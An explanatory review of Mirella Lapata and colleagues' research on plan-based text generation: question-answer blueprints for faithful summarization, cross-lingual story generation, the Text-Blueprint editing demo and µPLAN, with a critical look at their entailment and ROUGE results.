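# Mirella Lapata's work on multilingual and interactive plan-based text generation

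## The starting point: planning a text as questions and answers (2022)

Mirella Lapata is a professor of computer science at the University of Edinburgh, where she works on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. With colleagues at Edinburgh and Google, she has worked on making language models write more reliably by having them first write a short plan of what the text will mention. Much of this work concerns summarization, where a model can produce a fluent summary that includes something the original article does not support. Researchers call this a hallucination, and they call a summary faithful when its source supports everything in it.

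The problem was severe in the systems of the time. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. Another placed the election in 2016, which is correct but unfaithful to the article, because the article never mentions the year. The papers in this line of work mostly measure faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source, rather than truth in the wider sense.

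### From a list of names to a list of questions

A content plan is a short text that specifies what the output should mention and in what order. Older text-generation systems routinely built something similar, while neural summarizers usually generated the summary directly from the source. Plans had begun to return by 2019, when Ratish Puduppully, one of Lapata's doctoral students, and his co-authors used them to turn tables of data into prose.

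The immediate forerunner for summaries came from Google, in a paper Lapata did not co-author. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (Narayan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used entity plans, which are ordered lists of the names, dates and numbers that the summary will contain. For a sentence about the film *Frozen* as the latest Disney musical, the plan is "Frozen | Disney". Given a document d, the model first produces a plan c with probability p(c|d), then a summary s with probability p(s|c,d). A single model writes both as one continuous output. For training, the researchers extracted the entities from each human-written summary, put them in front of it, and trained the model to write the whole string.

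Planning of this sort made the summaries mention more of the right names, but it did not by itself make them faithful. Narayan and colleagues acknowledged that if the human-written summary contains a name that the article lacks, the model learns to plan such names too. On articles whose reference summaries used only names from the source, about 80% of the names in the ordinary model's summaries appeared in the article, against 75% for their most thoroughly trained planning model. The benefit came from being able to edit the plan. When the researchers deleted unsupported names from it and let the model write from what remained, the figure rose to 94%.

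An entity plan also leaves a good deal unsaid. "Ford" in a plan tells the model to mention Ford, and nothing about what Ford did. *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2022), by Shashi Narayan, Joshua Maynez, Lapata and six co-authors, filled this gap by pairing each item with a question. They called the resulting list of question-and-answer pairs a blueprint. (The journal version is Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2023).)

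The idea draws on the linguistic theory of Questions Under Discussion. In *Information structure in discourse*, first circulated in 1996, Roberts (2012) describes conversation as a game of shared inquiry, in which questions set up a range of possible answers and speakers choose among them by making assertions. An assertion is relevant if it addresses the question currently open. Most of these questions are implicit, and listeners reconstruct them from context and emphasis. On this view, even a plain paragraph of exposition answers a series of implicit questions, which a blueprint makes explicit. A blueprint simplifies the theory, though, because it is a flat list, whereas Roberts's questions form a hierarchy ordered by logical entailment, in which small questions serve larger ones.

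### How a summary becomes a blueprint

A model needs example blueprints to learn to write them, but summarization datasets contain only source documents and human-written summaries, known as references. Narayan, Maynez and colleagues therefore generated a blueprint for each reference automatically. Their worked example is a two-sentence summary about the Shelby Mustang, a high-performance variant of the Ford Mustang. Shelby American built the car from 1965 to 1968, and Ford built it from 1969 to 1970. Ford revived the Shelby name for a new high-performance model after the fifth-generation Mustang appeared in 2005.

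The procedure first generates far more questions than it needs. Software marks the names and noun phrases in the summary as possible answers, and a question-generation model writes a question for each. The Mustang summary yields 18 question-answer pairs, several with nearly the same question.

The next step is a round-trip check, in which a question-answering model answers each question. If its answer differs from the one used to generate the question, the check removes the pair. In one of the 18 candidate pairs, the question was about the last year in which Shelby American built the car, and the answer was 1970. The check removes this pair because the summary gives the year as 1968.

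The authors then cut the summary into propositions, pieces small enough to hold roughly one fact each. The cutting is crude: it follows punctuation, words such as "and" or "who", and prepositions. The Mustang summary falls into six pieces, and two filters use them to thin out the remaining questions:

- The Rheme filter keeps, for each proposition, the question whose answer stands furthest to the right. "Rheme" is a linguist's word for the new information in a sentence, which in English tends to follow what the reader already knows. Where two answers end at the same place, the longer one wins.
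- The Coverage filter removes overlap. It picks the pair that shares the most words with the summary, crosses those words off, picks the pair that best matches what is left, and continues until no remaining pair matches anything.

The four remaining pairs cover the years in which Shelby American built the car (1965 to 1968), who built it from 1969 to 1970 (Ford), when the fifth-generation Mustang came out (2005), and what the Shelby Mustang was revived as (a new high-performance model). A separate question about who built the car in the 1960s would be redundant because the question about the years already contains the words "Shelby American". The pairs follow the order in which their answers occur in the summary, so the list is an outline as well as a selection of content.

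None of these steps uses the source document. The round-trip check only tests whether a question fits the summary, so if the person who wrote the summary added a fact from memory, a question about that fact can pass every filter. Blueprints therefore have the same weakness that Narayan and colleagues had described in entity plans. A model trained on blueprints learns to plan what people wrote in their summaries, including facts that the source does not support.

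### Three ways of writing from a blueprint

The researchers trained three kinds of model on these examples, starting from the three-billion-parameter version of LongT5, a language model designed for long inputs. That was a respectable size for such experiments in 2022 but is small now, and all the results below come from models of that generation.

The global blueprint model writes the complete list of questions and answers, then the complete text. It follows the entity-plan method but uses a more detailed plan. The blueprint can be longer than the summary, which is a drawback because models of this type had trouble keeping long outputs organized.

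The multi-task model splits the job into two shorter tasks. In one, it writes the answers in order, followed by the text. In the other, it writes the questions for those answers. Readers can still see a full blueprint, but the model plans the text using only the answers, which makes the plan more like an entity plan.

The iterative blueprint model plans one sentence at a time. It generates the question-and-answer pairs for the first sentence, then the sentence itself, and then plans the next sentence based on the text so far. It never produces an outline of the whole text. For entity plans, Narayan and colleagues had found that planning a news summary entirely in advance worked better than planning it sentence by sentence, both in word overlap with the reference and in the choice of names. But these measures only assess similarity to a human-written summary, and a model can score poorly on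 them while staying close to its source.

### How the authors scored the texts

For faithfulness, Narayan, Maynez and colleagues used an entailment score. Entailment is the relation between a passage and a statement that follows from it, and a classifier can learn to recognise it from labelled examples. The score of a summary s with n sentences is

F(s) = (1/n) Σ E(D, s_i),

where D is the source, s_i is the i-th sentence, and E is the classifier's verdict on whether D entails that sentence, with 0.5 as the threshold. A four-sentence summary with three supported sentences scores 0.75, or 75 on the scale of 100 that the results use. The method comes from *TRUE* (2022), in which Or Honovich and colleagues compared automatic measures of factual consistency on 11 human-annotated datasets. Large entailment classifiers did well there, and so did methods that generate and answer questions; each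 kind caught some errors that the other missed.

ROUGE is the older and more common measure. It counts the words a generated text shares with the reference, and the variant used here is based on the longest sequences of words that occur in both in the same order. ROUGE is a weak measure of faithfulness because it penalizes correct paraphrases and barely lowers the score when an otherwise matching sentence has the wrong surname.

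The third measure, informativeness, uses a question-answering model that answers questions about the reference from the generated text alone. The score reflects how closely its answers match the expected ones. A summary that omits important facts scores poorly even if every sentence in it is sound.

### The results and what they cost

The experiments used three datasets. The task in AQuaMuSe, the source of the Mustang example, is to write a long answer to a question using several web documents. In WikiCatSum, the task is to write the opening of a Wikipedia article, also from several documents. In SummScreen, it is to write a recap of a television episode from its transcript. The baseline was LongT5, trained on the same data to write the text directly, without a plan.

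| Measure and dataset | Plain LongT5 | Iterative blueprint model |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, AQuaMuSe | 82.52 | 84.77 |
| Entailment, WikiCatSum | 56.11 | 64.37 |
| Entailment, SummScreen | 8.40 | 20.84 |
| ROUGE, AQuaMuSe | 61.43 | 56.48 |
| Share ranked best by human judges, AQuaMuSe | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Share ranked best by human judges, SummScreen | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The iterative model has the higher entailment score on all three datasets. The gain is about two points on AQuaMuSe, where the baseline was already good. It is eight points on WikiCatSum and twelve on SummScreen, where the score more than doubles to 20.84. That is still very low. Taken literally, it means that the classifier found no support for about four sentences in five. The classifier may have missed some support, because a recap can describe an argument between two characters that appears in the source only as pages of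 dialogue. Such errors would affect the comparison between the models less than the absolute scores.

The iterative model's drawbacks are clearest on AQuaMuSe. It loses five ROUGE points there, which could just mean that it phrases things differently from the reference. But human judges also preferred plain LongT5, ranking its texts best 49% of the time against 30% for the iterative model, a statistically significant difference. On SummScreen, they slightly preferred the iterative model, but the margin was too small to count as a difference.

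Plain LongT5 also had the highest informativeness score on all three datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the blueprint models are "more informative". The scores are consistent with a model becoming more faithful partly by saying less, or by keeping to safer statements, but they don't prove it. They support the narrower conclusion that, in these experiments, planning one sentence at a time raised the entailment score, and that on AQuaMuSe readers liked the resulting texts less.

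Much therefore depends on the entailment score. In the paper's own check, it correlated with human ratings of faithfulness at 0.774, which is high for an automatic measure. Maynez and colleagues had earlier found that entailment tracked faithfulness better than ROUGE did. However, Narayan and colleagues concluded that entailment was unreliable for some of their news articles, though they used an older and much smaller classifier.

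Later studies of other kinds of text report lower figures. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of automatically written hotel highlights, entailment correlated only moderately with human judgement but was still among the best ready-made options. For summaries of clinical trials, *Faithful by Design* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.304 over 51 annotated examples, with the weakest agreement on unsupported claims, which plans are supposed to prevent. These studies used different texts and set-ups, so they do not overturn the 0.774, but they are a reason not to assume it holds elsewhere.

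Averaging over sentences creates a further problem. By the strict definition, a single invented sentence makes a summary unfaithful, yet a ten-sentence summary with one invented sentence scores 90. Human ratings may not expose the problem, because people seem to average too. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, compared human verdicts on whole summaries with sentence-by-sentence verdicts from five language models. On two of four benchmarks, the human verdicts agreed better with the average over sentences than with the strict rule for all five models; on the other two, this held for three of the five. An annotator also checked the sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed as faithful. Most of those sentences did contain errors, including 24 out of 27 on one benchmark. If the raters in the blueprint study also averaged, a high correlation with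 their ratings would partly reflect a shared leniency. A reader also cannot work out from an average of 84.77 on AQuaMuSe how many of the summaries were free of invention.

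## User control: editing a plan, and writing stories in other languages from an English plan

If a model writes from a plan, a person can change what the text contains by writing or editing the plan, without retraining the model. In a December 2022 study, Lapata and her colleagues gave a model plans in English, which it turned into stories in German, Russian and Italian. In Text-Blueprint, their 2023 web demonstration, a model planned a summary and the user could edit the plan.

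### Stories from an English plan

In *Little Red Riding Hood Goes Around the Globe*, Razumovskaia, Maynez and colleagues (2022) asked whether planning helps when the plan and the story are in different languages. Unlike a summary, a story has no source document to be faithful to. It only has to match the plan, and the model is supposed to invent the rest.

The researchers built the ASPEN dataset from a project that translates illustrated African children's stories into many languages. They kept stories that had an English version and left out picture books made up of lines like "Here is a zebra." The dataset covers 31 languages, most with 28 stories each. The experiments used only German and Italian, with 28 stories each, and Russian, with 10.

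One of the stories explains why animals behave differently around cars. Goat, Dog and Cow share a taxi. Cow pays her fare, Dog pays too much and never gets his change, and Goat runs off without paying. The researchers compared four kinds of English prompt for stories like this one:

- An entity plan lists the characters, places and objects.
- A plot outline is the short summary that came with the original story.
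- A three-act plan answers four questions, which are the same for every story: what the setup is, what the main conflict is, what solution the character finds, and what the story ends with.
- A story-completion prompt gives the first two sentences of the English story, for the model to carry on in the other language.

The researchers used PaLM, a large Google language model whose training data was about 80% English, without training it further. They showed it three example plans with their stories, then gave it a new plan and a label such as "German story:" to generate a story. They compared the results with those of mT5, a smaller multilingual model trained on the same three examples. As an upper bound, they ran the complete English stories through Google Translate.

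PaLM's Italian versions of the taxi story varied greatly depending on the plan. With the three-act plan, Goat runs away without paying and Dog goes back for his change. With the entity plan, the animals take a bus to another village and the driver laughs at them. With the plot outline, a goat keeps asking the other animals the same questions about visiting a friend.

Native speakers then rated 285 stories, 57 from each of five systems. They did not rate stories from the story-completion prompt. Three people rated each story from 1 to 3 on four qualities, and the paper gives the averages on a scale from 0 to 1.

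| System | Relevance to the prompt | Fluency | Coherence | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, three-act plan | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| PaLM, plot outline | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| PaLM, entity plan | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Google Translate, full English story | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| mT5 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

Among the PaLM stories, those from three-act plans scored highest on every measure, although the differences in fluency were not statistically significant. Razumovskaia and colleagues concluded that three-act plans written as questions and answers give more control and produce more coherent stories.

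However, the relevance scores partly reflect the rating instructions, which told raters to give the lowest mark to a story with "a lot of extra details not mentioned in the prompt". A list of names contains hardly any details, so almost any story written from it has to add many. An entity plan would therefore score badly even if PaLM used every name on the list.

The three-act plans also contained the most information about the plot. Their questions never changed, so everything specific to a story was in the answers, which amount to a few sentences of synopsis. In a 2022 blueprint, by contrast, the questions also contain specific content. Giving PaLM the same synopsis without the questions would have tested whether they helped, but the study did not include that comparison. It supports only the less surprising claim that a more detailed plan produces a story closer to the plan.

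More detailed plans also made the results less sensitive to the wording of the label that comes just before the story. The researchers tried four wordings. With entity plans, the stories' overlap with the human versions, measured by a variant of ROUGE, ranged from 12.9 to 20.7. With three-act plans, it stayed between 21.6 and 22.7. A person using three-act plans would have less need to search for the right wording.

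The drawback of three-act plans was that their stories were less inventive. They averaged 306 word pieces, against 448 for stories from entity plans and 529 for the human versions. Only 39% contained any dialogue, compared with 67% of those from entity plans.

A story's coherence is a poor sign of how well the plan controls it. For example, mT5 wrote much the same story regardless of the plan, so its relevance score was zero, but raters found its stories as coherent as those from three-act plans.

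Writing in a language other than English seems to have done little harm to the stories. PaLM's three-act stories had an overlap of 23.5 with the human versions in English and an average of 22.7 in the other three languages. The evidence is weakest for Russian, where the ratings cover only seven stories per system and the three-act stories averaged 100 word pieces, compared with 453 for the human versions.

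Google Translate probably achieved near-perfect relevance because it had the whole English story to work from, whereas someone who has only a plan has nothing to translate. The result suggests that a model could instead write the story in English and then translate it. Razumovskaia and colleagues left translation-based methods for future work, so the study does not establish that writing directly in the other language is better. The study also did not have anyone edit a plan and compare the stories before and after.

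### A session with Text-Blueprint

The second project is about editing. In *Text-Blueprint*, Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2023) built a web page where a user can inspect a summary's blueprint and edit it to change the summary. The models were again versions of LongT5, trained on AQuaMuSe.

A session starts with a query, such as "What is the Titanic known for?" A retrieval system finds relevant web pages and shows their text in tabs, with the address of each page. The model reads the query and the pages, then writes a blueprint at the top right and a summary below it. The blueprint for the Titanic includes questions about what kind of ship it was and what it hit. The user can click on parts of the blueprint to leave them out and ask for a new summary. In one of the three modes, the user can also type in new questions.

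Editing the blueprint changes the summary because a language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and each choice depends on the input and everything it has written so far. The global blueprint model writes its blueprint b before it starts the summary s. When the user changes the blueprint to b′, the software puts b′ in place of b, and the model continues from there to write a new summary s′.

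This method needs no retraining, but it doesn't guarantee that the summary will follow the plan. Editing the blueprint relies on the model having learned from its training examples that summaries usually match the blueprints that precede them.

The global model requires an answer with every question, but users who add a question to the plan usually don't know its answer. Huot and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on the same data with the answers removed. Its plans contain only questions, so a user can add one without knowing the answer. However, because the plan no longer includes answers, the user can't spot a wrong one until the summary is finished.

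### What a person can catch

The main example of a useful edit uses the query "Why is the sky blue?" The first question in the model's blueprint is what scatters light less than air molecules do, and its answer is "the Sun". That is wrong, but the retrieved pages mention the Sun, so a program that only checks whether each answer occurs in the source would accept the pair. A person can remove it. In the example, the user keeps a few of the other pairs and gets a two-sentence summary explaining that blue light has a short wavelength and scatters more than red light. Keeping more pairs gives a longer summary that also covers red skies at sunset.

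The longer summary also contains a mistake. It states that the atmosphere absorbs the shorter wavelengths at sunset, when it mostly scatters them out of the light's path. A pair in the blueprint has the same mistake, and the example presents the resulting summary as a success. Someone who asks why the sky is blue may not be able to tell which pairs are wrong. Huot and colleagues acknowledge that people may struggle to think of questions about an unfamiliar topic, and spotting bad answers must be at least as hard.

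Other errors never appear in the plan. In a question-only example about the Statue of Liberty, the first summary has the French marshal Nicolas Luckner, who was guillotined in 1794, presenting the statue to the American ambassador in 1881. The plan covers to whom France presented the statue and in what city, but not who presented it, so the user had no question to remove. The user instead replaced a question about Gustave Eiffel with one about how the statue travelled to New York. Luckner disappeared from the new summary, although the edit had nothing to do with him. The new summary mentions that the statue went to New York but doesn't answer the new question about how it got there.

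Another risk is that the model will answer a question added by a user even when the retrieved pages contain no answer. For a summary about an American law protecting eagles, a user added a question about whether Native Americans can ask for a permit. The new summary ends with "Native Americans may ask for an eagle permit." This is true, but it only turns the question into a statement, and the example does not show what the retrieved pages contained on the subject. In another example, a user asked whether the actress who plays Cersei Lannister in *Game of Thrones* had won any awards. The summary mentioned "widespread critical acclaim" but named no award.

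### How closely the text follows the plan

The authors chose these examples, and Text-Blueprint comes with no measurements. The nearest thing to a test of editing is in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, where a program edited the plan by removing question-and-answer pairs whose questions the source could not answer. The model then wrote from the remaining pairs. In a second experiment, the researchers made the iterative blueprint model use one pair for each sentence. This produced simpler sentences, with no check against the source. The table gives the results for the iterative model.

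| Measure and dataset | Original blueprint | Unanswerable pairs removed | One pair per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, AQuaMuSe | 84.77 | 85.50 | 85.74 |
| Entailment, WikiCatSum | 64.37 | 66.56 | 65.42 |
| Entailment, SummScreen | 20.84 | 24.12 | 24.80 |
| ROUGE, AQuaMuSe | 56.48 | 56.30 | 55.57 |
| ROUGE, WikiCatSum | 39.53 | 38.80 | 38.80 |
| ROUGE, SummScreen | 29.86 | 28.10 | 27.94 |

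Removing the unanswerable pairs raised the entailment score on all three datasets, for the global and multi-task models as well as the iterative one. ROUGE fell only slightly. But in the paper's tests, the iterative model's gain was statistically significant only on WikiCatSum, which has over 9,000 test examples. On AQuaMuSe and SummScreen, its original score was not significantly below the best one. The rise was largest on SummScreen, but that dataset has only 337 test examples.

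Using one pair per sentence gave results statistically indistinguishable from the filter's, although nobody checked those pairs against the source. Part of the filter's benefit may therefore come from having the model attempt less in each sentence rather than from removing unsupported facts. Human judges, who compared the summaries with the reference for relevance and fluency, saw little benefit from the filter. On AQuaMuSe they ranked the filtered version best 31% of the time and the original 30%; on SummScreen the figures were 39% and 44%.

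In a separate evaluation, annotators tested the control claim more directly by looking in each summary for every question-and-answer pair from its blueprint. They checked 100 examples from each dataset and recorded how many pairs were missing and how many the summary contradicted.

On AQuaMuSe, the summaries followed their blueprints closely. The global model left out 6.3% of the pairs and contradicted 4.1%, and the iterative model left out 5.0% and contradicted 2.5%. Some of these mismatches are probably noise in the questions or the annotation, because the annotators also marked 3.6% of pairs as absent from the human-written summaries, even though the researchers had generated those pairs from the summaries themselves.

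SummScreen, which has television transcripts and much longer blueprints, was harder. The iterative model left out 12.0% of the pairs, the global model 26.6%, and the multi-task model, which writes text from the answers alone, 63.0%.

The annotators also rated how much information a summary contained that was not in its blueprint, from 1 for none to 3 for a lot. The global model averaged between 1.7 and 1.8 on all three datasets. Because the model adds some unplanned material, deleting something from the plan does not reliably keep it out of the text. For the iterative model on SummScreen, the rating rose from 1.53 to 1.89 after the filter removed pairs, possibly because the model filled some of the gaps itself. On WikiCatSum, the rating fell.

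These figures apply only partly to what a user of Text-Blueprint can do. The iterative model had the best entailment scores, but in the demonstration users can read its blueprints and not edit them. They can edit blueprints with the global model, whose entailment score on AQuaMuSe was about one point above that of plain LongT5 (83.64 against 82.52), and with the question-only model. Only the question-only model lets users add questions, and the authors published no scores for it.

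### What the authors left open

Huot and colleagues expected editing by hand to improve faithfulness more than automatic filtering, because a person can also remove wrong answers and irrelevant questions. That is plausible, and the sky example supports it, but they left measuring the effect of human edits, such as removing, reordering and adding questions, to future work and ran no user study. They cite earlier research in which people preferred summarizers they could adjust and trusted them more, but that research concerned other systems, and greater trust is only a benefit if the summaries are reliable.

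The demonstration was in English, so each project tested a different part of a multilingual writing tool. One generated text in another language from an English plan, and the other let a user edit the plan and see the result.

The paper warns about misinformation, describing current systems as "still far from being perfect" in factual consistency and advising care in their use. It reports that typical queries produced no harmful speech, but suggests filtering both queries and output because people could still abuse such a system.

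It is unclear whether anyone outside Google can still try Huot and colleagues' system. They promised in their paper to release the code and trained models, but the paper's archive record lists only the paper and a video. The 2022 blueprint paper promised models and data in a shared Google repository on GitHub. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed that repository as still online in 2025, but its entry covers the whole repository and does not confirm that the blueprint files are there.

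## µPLAN: a list of entities as a bridge between languages

In cross-lingual summarization, a model takes a document in one language and summarizes it in another, for instance to give Czech readers the gist of an English article. It has to pick out what matters and express it in the other language, and a mistake in either step ends up in the summary. Training examples are scarce because people rarely summarize a document in a language other than its own.

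Names cause much of the difficulty in cross-lingual summarization. In *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization*, Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had recent models summarize English news articles in 24 languages. One article mentioned that the football club Hibs would play Falkirk in the Scottish Cup semi-finals. The German summary got this right, but the match became the final in the Hungarian summary, and the competition became the "Champions Cup" in the Turkish one.

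In *µPLAN*, Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2023), a team that again included Lapata, trained a model to settle the names first. Before the summary, the model writes an entity plan that gives each item in both languages. (The conference version is Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2024).)

### From hyperlinks to a two-language plan

µPLAN builds its plans from entities rather than questions and answers for two reasons. Hallucinations often involve entities, and public databases already record an entity's names in different languages, so nobody has to translate the plan.

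To make the training plans, software collects the hyperlinks in each reference summary, which is the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article. It looks up each linked page in Wikidata, a database that gives every entity an ID and lists its names in many languages. Southern California, for example, is Q844837, and its German name is "Südkalifornien". The software then writes each entity's standard name in both the source language and the summary's language.

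One example pairs an English article about the mathematician Richard Brauer with a Czech summary. In translation, the summary describes him as a German mathematician living in the USA, who worked mainly in abstract algebra and number theory and founded modular representation theory. Its plan has five items:

| Wording in the Czech summary | English name in the plan | Czech name in the plan |
|---|---|---|
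| německý ("German") | German Empire | Německé císařství |
| matematik | mathematician | matematik |
| USA | United States of America | Spojené státy americké |
| abstraktní algebry | algebra | algebra |
| teorie čísel | number theory | teorie čísel |

Using standard names removes grammatical endings ("algebry" becomes "algebra") and spells out abbreviations, but it can also lose detail, such as the word "abstract". The plan omits Brauer, probably because Wikipedia articles seldom link to themselves. It also omits modular representation theory. The plan doesn't show how the items are related, so "United States of America" could equally be where Brauer was born.

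Training follows the earlier method for English entity plans, in which one model learns to generate the plan and then the summary. The model here was the 3.7-billion-parameter version of mT5. After training, it generates both sets of names from a new article without access to the hyperlinks or Wikidata.

The method avoids mistranslation only in the training plans, though Huot and colleagues describe it as doing so "altogether". In one of their examples, the model's German summary calls the thistle genus *Carduus* "Die Stiele" ("the stalks"). They suggest looking up the names in a database while the model is writing, but they did not try it.

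### The articles and the competing systems

The training data came from XWikis, a dataset that Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2022) describe in *Models and Datasets for Cross-Lingual Summarisation*. A Wikipedia article usually opens with an overview, so they treated the opening as a summary of the rest. They matched articles on the same subject across English, German, French and Czech, and paired the body in one language with the opening in another. This produced hundreds of thousands of examples for most language pairs without anyone writing new summaries.

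Different volunteers write each language's article, so a Czech opening can contain facts that the English body lacks. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata asked bilingual judges to check 20 examples for each of three language pairs, all with English summaries. The judges found support for 77.4% of the summary sentences when the document was in French, 66.2% when it was in German and 60.5% when it was in Czech. The training plans therefore include some unsupported facts, as the English ones do.

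Huot and colleagues compared µPLAN with a no-plan baseline, the same mT5 model trained to write the summary directly. They also tested two pipelines that used Google Translate. One translated the document before summarizing it, and the other translated the finished summary.

### Summaries of English articles

The main experiments started from English articles. The results against the no-plan baseline were as follows:

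| Language of the summary | ROUGE, no plan | ROUGE, µPLAN | Entailment, no plan | Entailment, µPLAN | Gain in entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 37.57 | 39.53 | 53.54 | 56.16 | 2.62 |
| Czech | 32.74 | 33.18 | 33.79 | 37.70 | 3.91 |
| German | 38.58 | 38.94 | 38.92 | 42.98 | 4.06 |
| French | 41.36 | 41.57 | 40.83 | 52.72 | 11.89 |
| Average | 37.56 | 38.30 | 41.77 | 47.39 | 5.62 |

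µPLAN scored higher in every row, and it also beat both translation pipelines, which averaged 42.32 and 40.84 on entailment. But French supplies more than half of the total gain in entailment. Without it, the average gain falls from 5.62 points to 3.53. The authors do not explain why French benefited so much more than German, for which they had nearly as many training examples.

The average gain in ROUGE also overstates the cross-lingual improvement, because it includes English summaries of English articles. Those improved by almost two points, while the gain for each of the other three languages was less than half a point. The plan therefore hardly changed how closely the cross-lingual summaries matched the references, so the argument for using it depends on faithfulness.

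### Summaries in English

The authors also tested the opposite direction, with summaries in English. They write that µPLAN "consistently outperforms" the baseline and the translation pipelines on both measures and in both directions. Their entailment scores for English summaries do not bear this out:

| Language of the document | Translate, then summarize | Summarize, then translate | No plan | µPLAN |
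|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.29 | 66.46 | 51.79 | 60.71 |
| Czech | 45.39 | 30.39 | 30.14 | 30.81 |
| German | 45.20 | 42.17 | 35.22 | 41.16 |
| French | 41.63 | 39.81 | 32.58 | 39.34 |
| Average | 48.88 | 44.71 | 37.43 | 43.00 |

µPLAN beat the no-plan baseline by more than five points, but both pipelines averaged higher than µPLAN. On ROUGE it did have the best average, at 34.36 against 33.92 for the baseline, although the baseline was ahead for Czech documents.

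Huot and colleagues acknowledge that translating the document first gave the best entailment scores, and they offer two reasons. Machine translation tends to drop information, which leaves less to get wrong, and the classifier has an easier task because it compares an English summary with an English translation of the document. Neither reason explains the top row, where both pipelines scored higher than µPLAN even though every system worked in English and there was nothing to translate.

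Ryu and colleagues found that whether translation pipelines or direct summarization works better depends on the model. With a two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the pipelines generally did better. With the nine-billion-parameter version, direct summaries were slightly ahead on most measures. They used a language model to score the summaries and did not test plans.

### Scoring faithfulness across two languages

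A further problem with most of these entailment scores is that the classifier had to decide whether an English document supports, say, a Czech sentence, but had learned from pairs of texts in the same language. No cross-lingual training set existed, so it was trained on XNLI, a collection of such same-language pairs in 15 languages.

Huot and colleagues checked the classifier by scoring the no-plan baseline's summaries in three ways. They applied it directly to the two languages, applied it after translating one text into the other's language, and used an English classifier after translating everything into English. For English articles with French summaries, the three scores were 41.32, 35.74 and 43.09. For Czech summaries, they were 35.88, 31.15 and 32.09. They concluded that the direct method works well. However, the methods differ by about as much as µPLAN gained over the baseline in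 Czech and German, and the check compares automatic scores only with one another, not with human judgments.

For English summaries, direct scores were about five points lower than those from the English classifier, which partly supports the paper's explanation of why translating first did so well. A five-point difference would account for µPLAN's deficit on German and French documents, but not its deficit of more than 14 points on Czech ones.

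Other studies give reasons for both confidence and doubt:

- Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022), in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, another paper with Lapata as a co-author, trained a classifier of the same type and size on XNLI and a set of English examples. It reached 90% accuracy on XNLI's own test and did almost as well as the best English-only classifier on English summaries and other texts. But it judged only 41% of the human-written news summaries in their training data to be supported, on average across 45 languages. The authors could not rule out that some of this was classifier error.
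- Qiu, Ziser and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multilingual Summarisation*, tested a much smaller classifier trained on XNLI. It separated faithful from unfaithful summaries with 52.9% accuracy, little better than guessing. Its correlation with human preferences was 0.22, against 0.45 for a classifier they had built for the purpose. The accuracy test favoured their own classifier, since its training data came from the same process as the test, and the human comparison covered only nine documents per language.
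- Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, trained language models to judge faithfulness and found that adding XNLI examples did not help. Translating everything into English first often made the judgements worse, although it helped with Hindi. Scores based on translation are therefore not a safe standard for checking the direct ones.
- Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, compared four large language models with human annotators. All four agreed less with people about faithfulness in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o's correlation, for example, fell from 0.61 to 0.52.

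These studies mostly evaluated texts in the same language as their source, so the accuracy of µPLAN's cross-lingual scores is uncertain. The comparison with the no-plan baseline is the most reliable, because the classifier scored both systems on the same pair of languages.

### What bilingual readers preferred

The human study did not use the classifier. Huot and colleagues recruited 178 raters and collected judgements on 100 summaries in each of three languages, Czech, German and French, all written from English articles. Each rater saw an article with two summaries, answered yes or no on whether each summary was coherent, accurate (faithful to the article) and informative, and then chose the better one.

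| µPLAN against the no-plan baseline | µPLAN better | Baseline better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 13.3% | 7.0% | 79.7% |
| Informativeness | 20.0% | 11.7% | 68.3% |
| Coherence | 6.3% | 7.0% | 86.7% |
| Overall preference | 41.0% | 24.7% | 34.3% |

The differences in accuracy and informativeness were statistically significant. This is better evidence for planning than the 2022 study of English blueprints, in which readers of one dataset preferred the summaries written without a plan. The effect on accuracy is small, though. µPLAN won about 40 of 300 comparisons and lost about 21. A tie could mean that both summaries were accurate or that neither was, so these figures do not show how often µPLAN's summaries were accurate.

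Raters found no significant difference between µPLAN's summaries and the references. For accuracy, this is a modest achievement because many reference sentences lack support in the article. The study did not include the translation pipelines.

The French summaries of an article on the Hill of Tara, an ancient site in Ireland, show that a more informative summary can still be wrong. The baseline's summary was a single sentence that placed the hill in County Dublin. µPLAN's summary added that the hill was once the seat of the kings of Ireland and, in mythology, the capital of the Tuatha Dé Danann, a supernatural race, but it placed the hill east of Dublin. Both locations are wrong, as Tara is in County Meath, north-west of the city. A plan that lists "Dublin" cannot prevent µPLAN's error, because it does not specify where the hill is in relation to the city.

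### Language pairs without training examples

Large cross-lingual datasets will never exist for most pairs of languages, so µPLAN tests zero-shot transfer. To test Czech summaries of English articles, for example, it removes all such pairs from the training data but keeps Czech summaries of Czech articles, and German and French summaries of English ones.

µPLAN did better than the no-plan baseline in all three languages. ROUGE rose from 15.10 to 18.64 in Czech, from 17.50 to 19.18 in German and from 18.54 to 23.61 in French. Entailment rose by 4.09, 3.29 and 0.45 points, so the large French gain from the main experiment disappeared.

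Without the examples, µPLAN's ROUGE was still only about half as high as with them, so the plan was far from a substitute for them. But its entailment score in German was higher without the examples (48.80) than with them (42.98).

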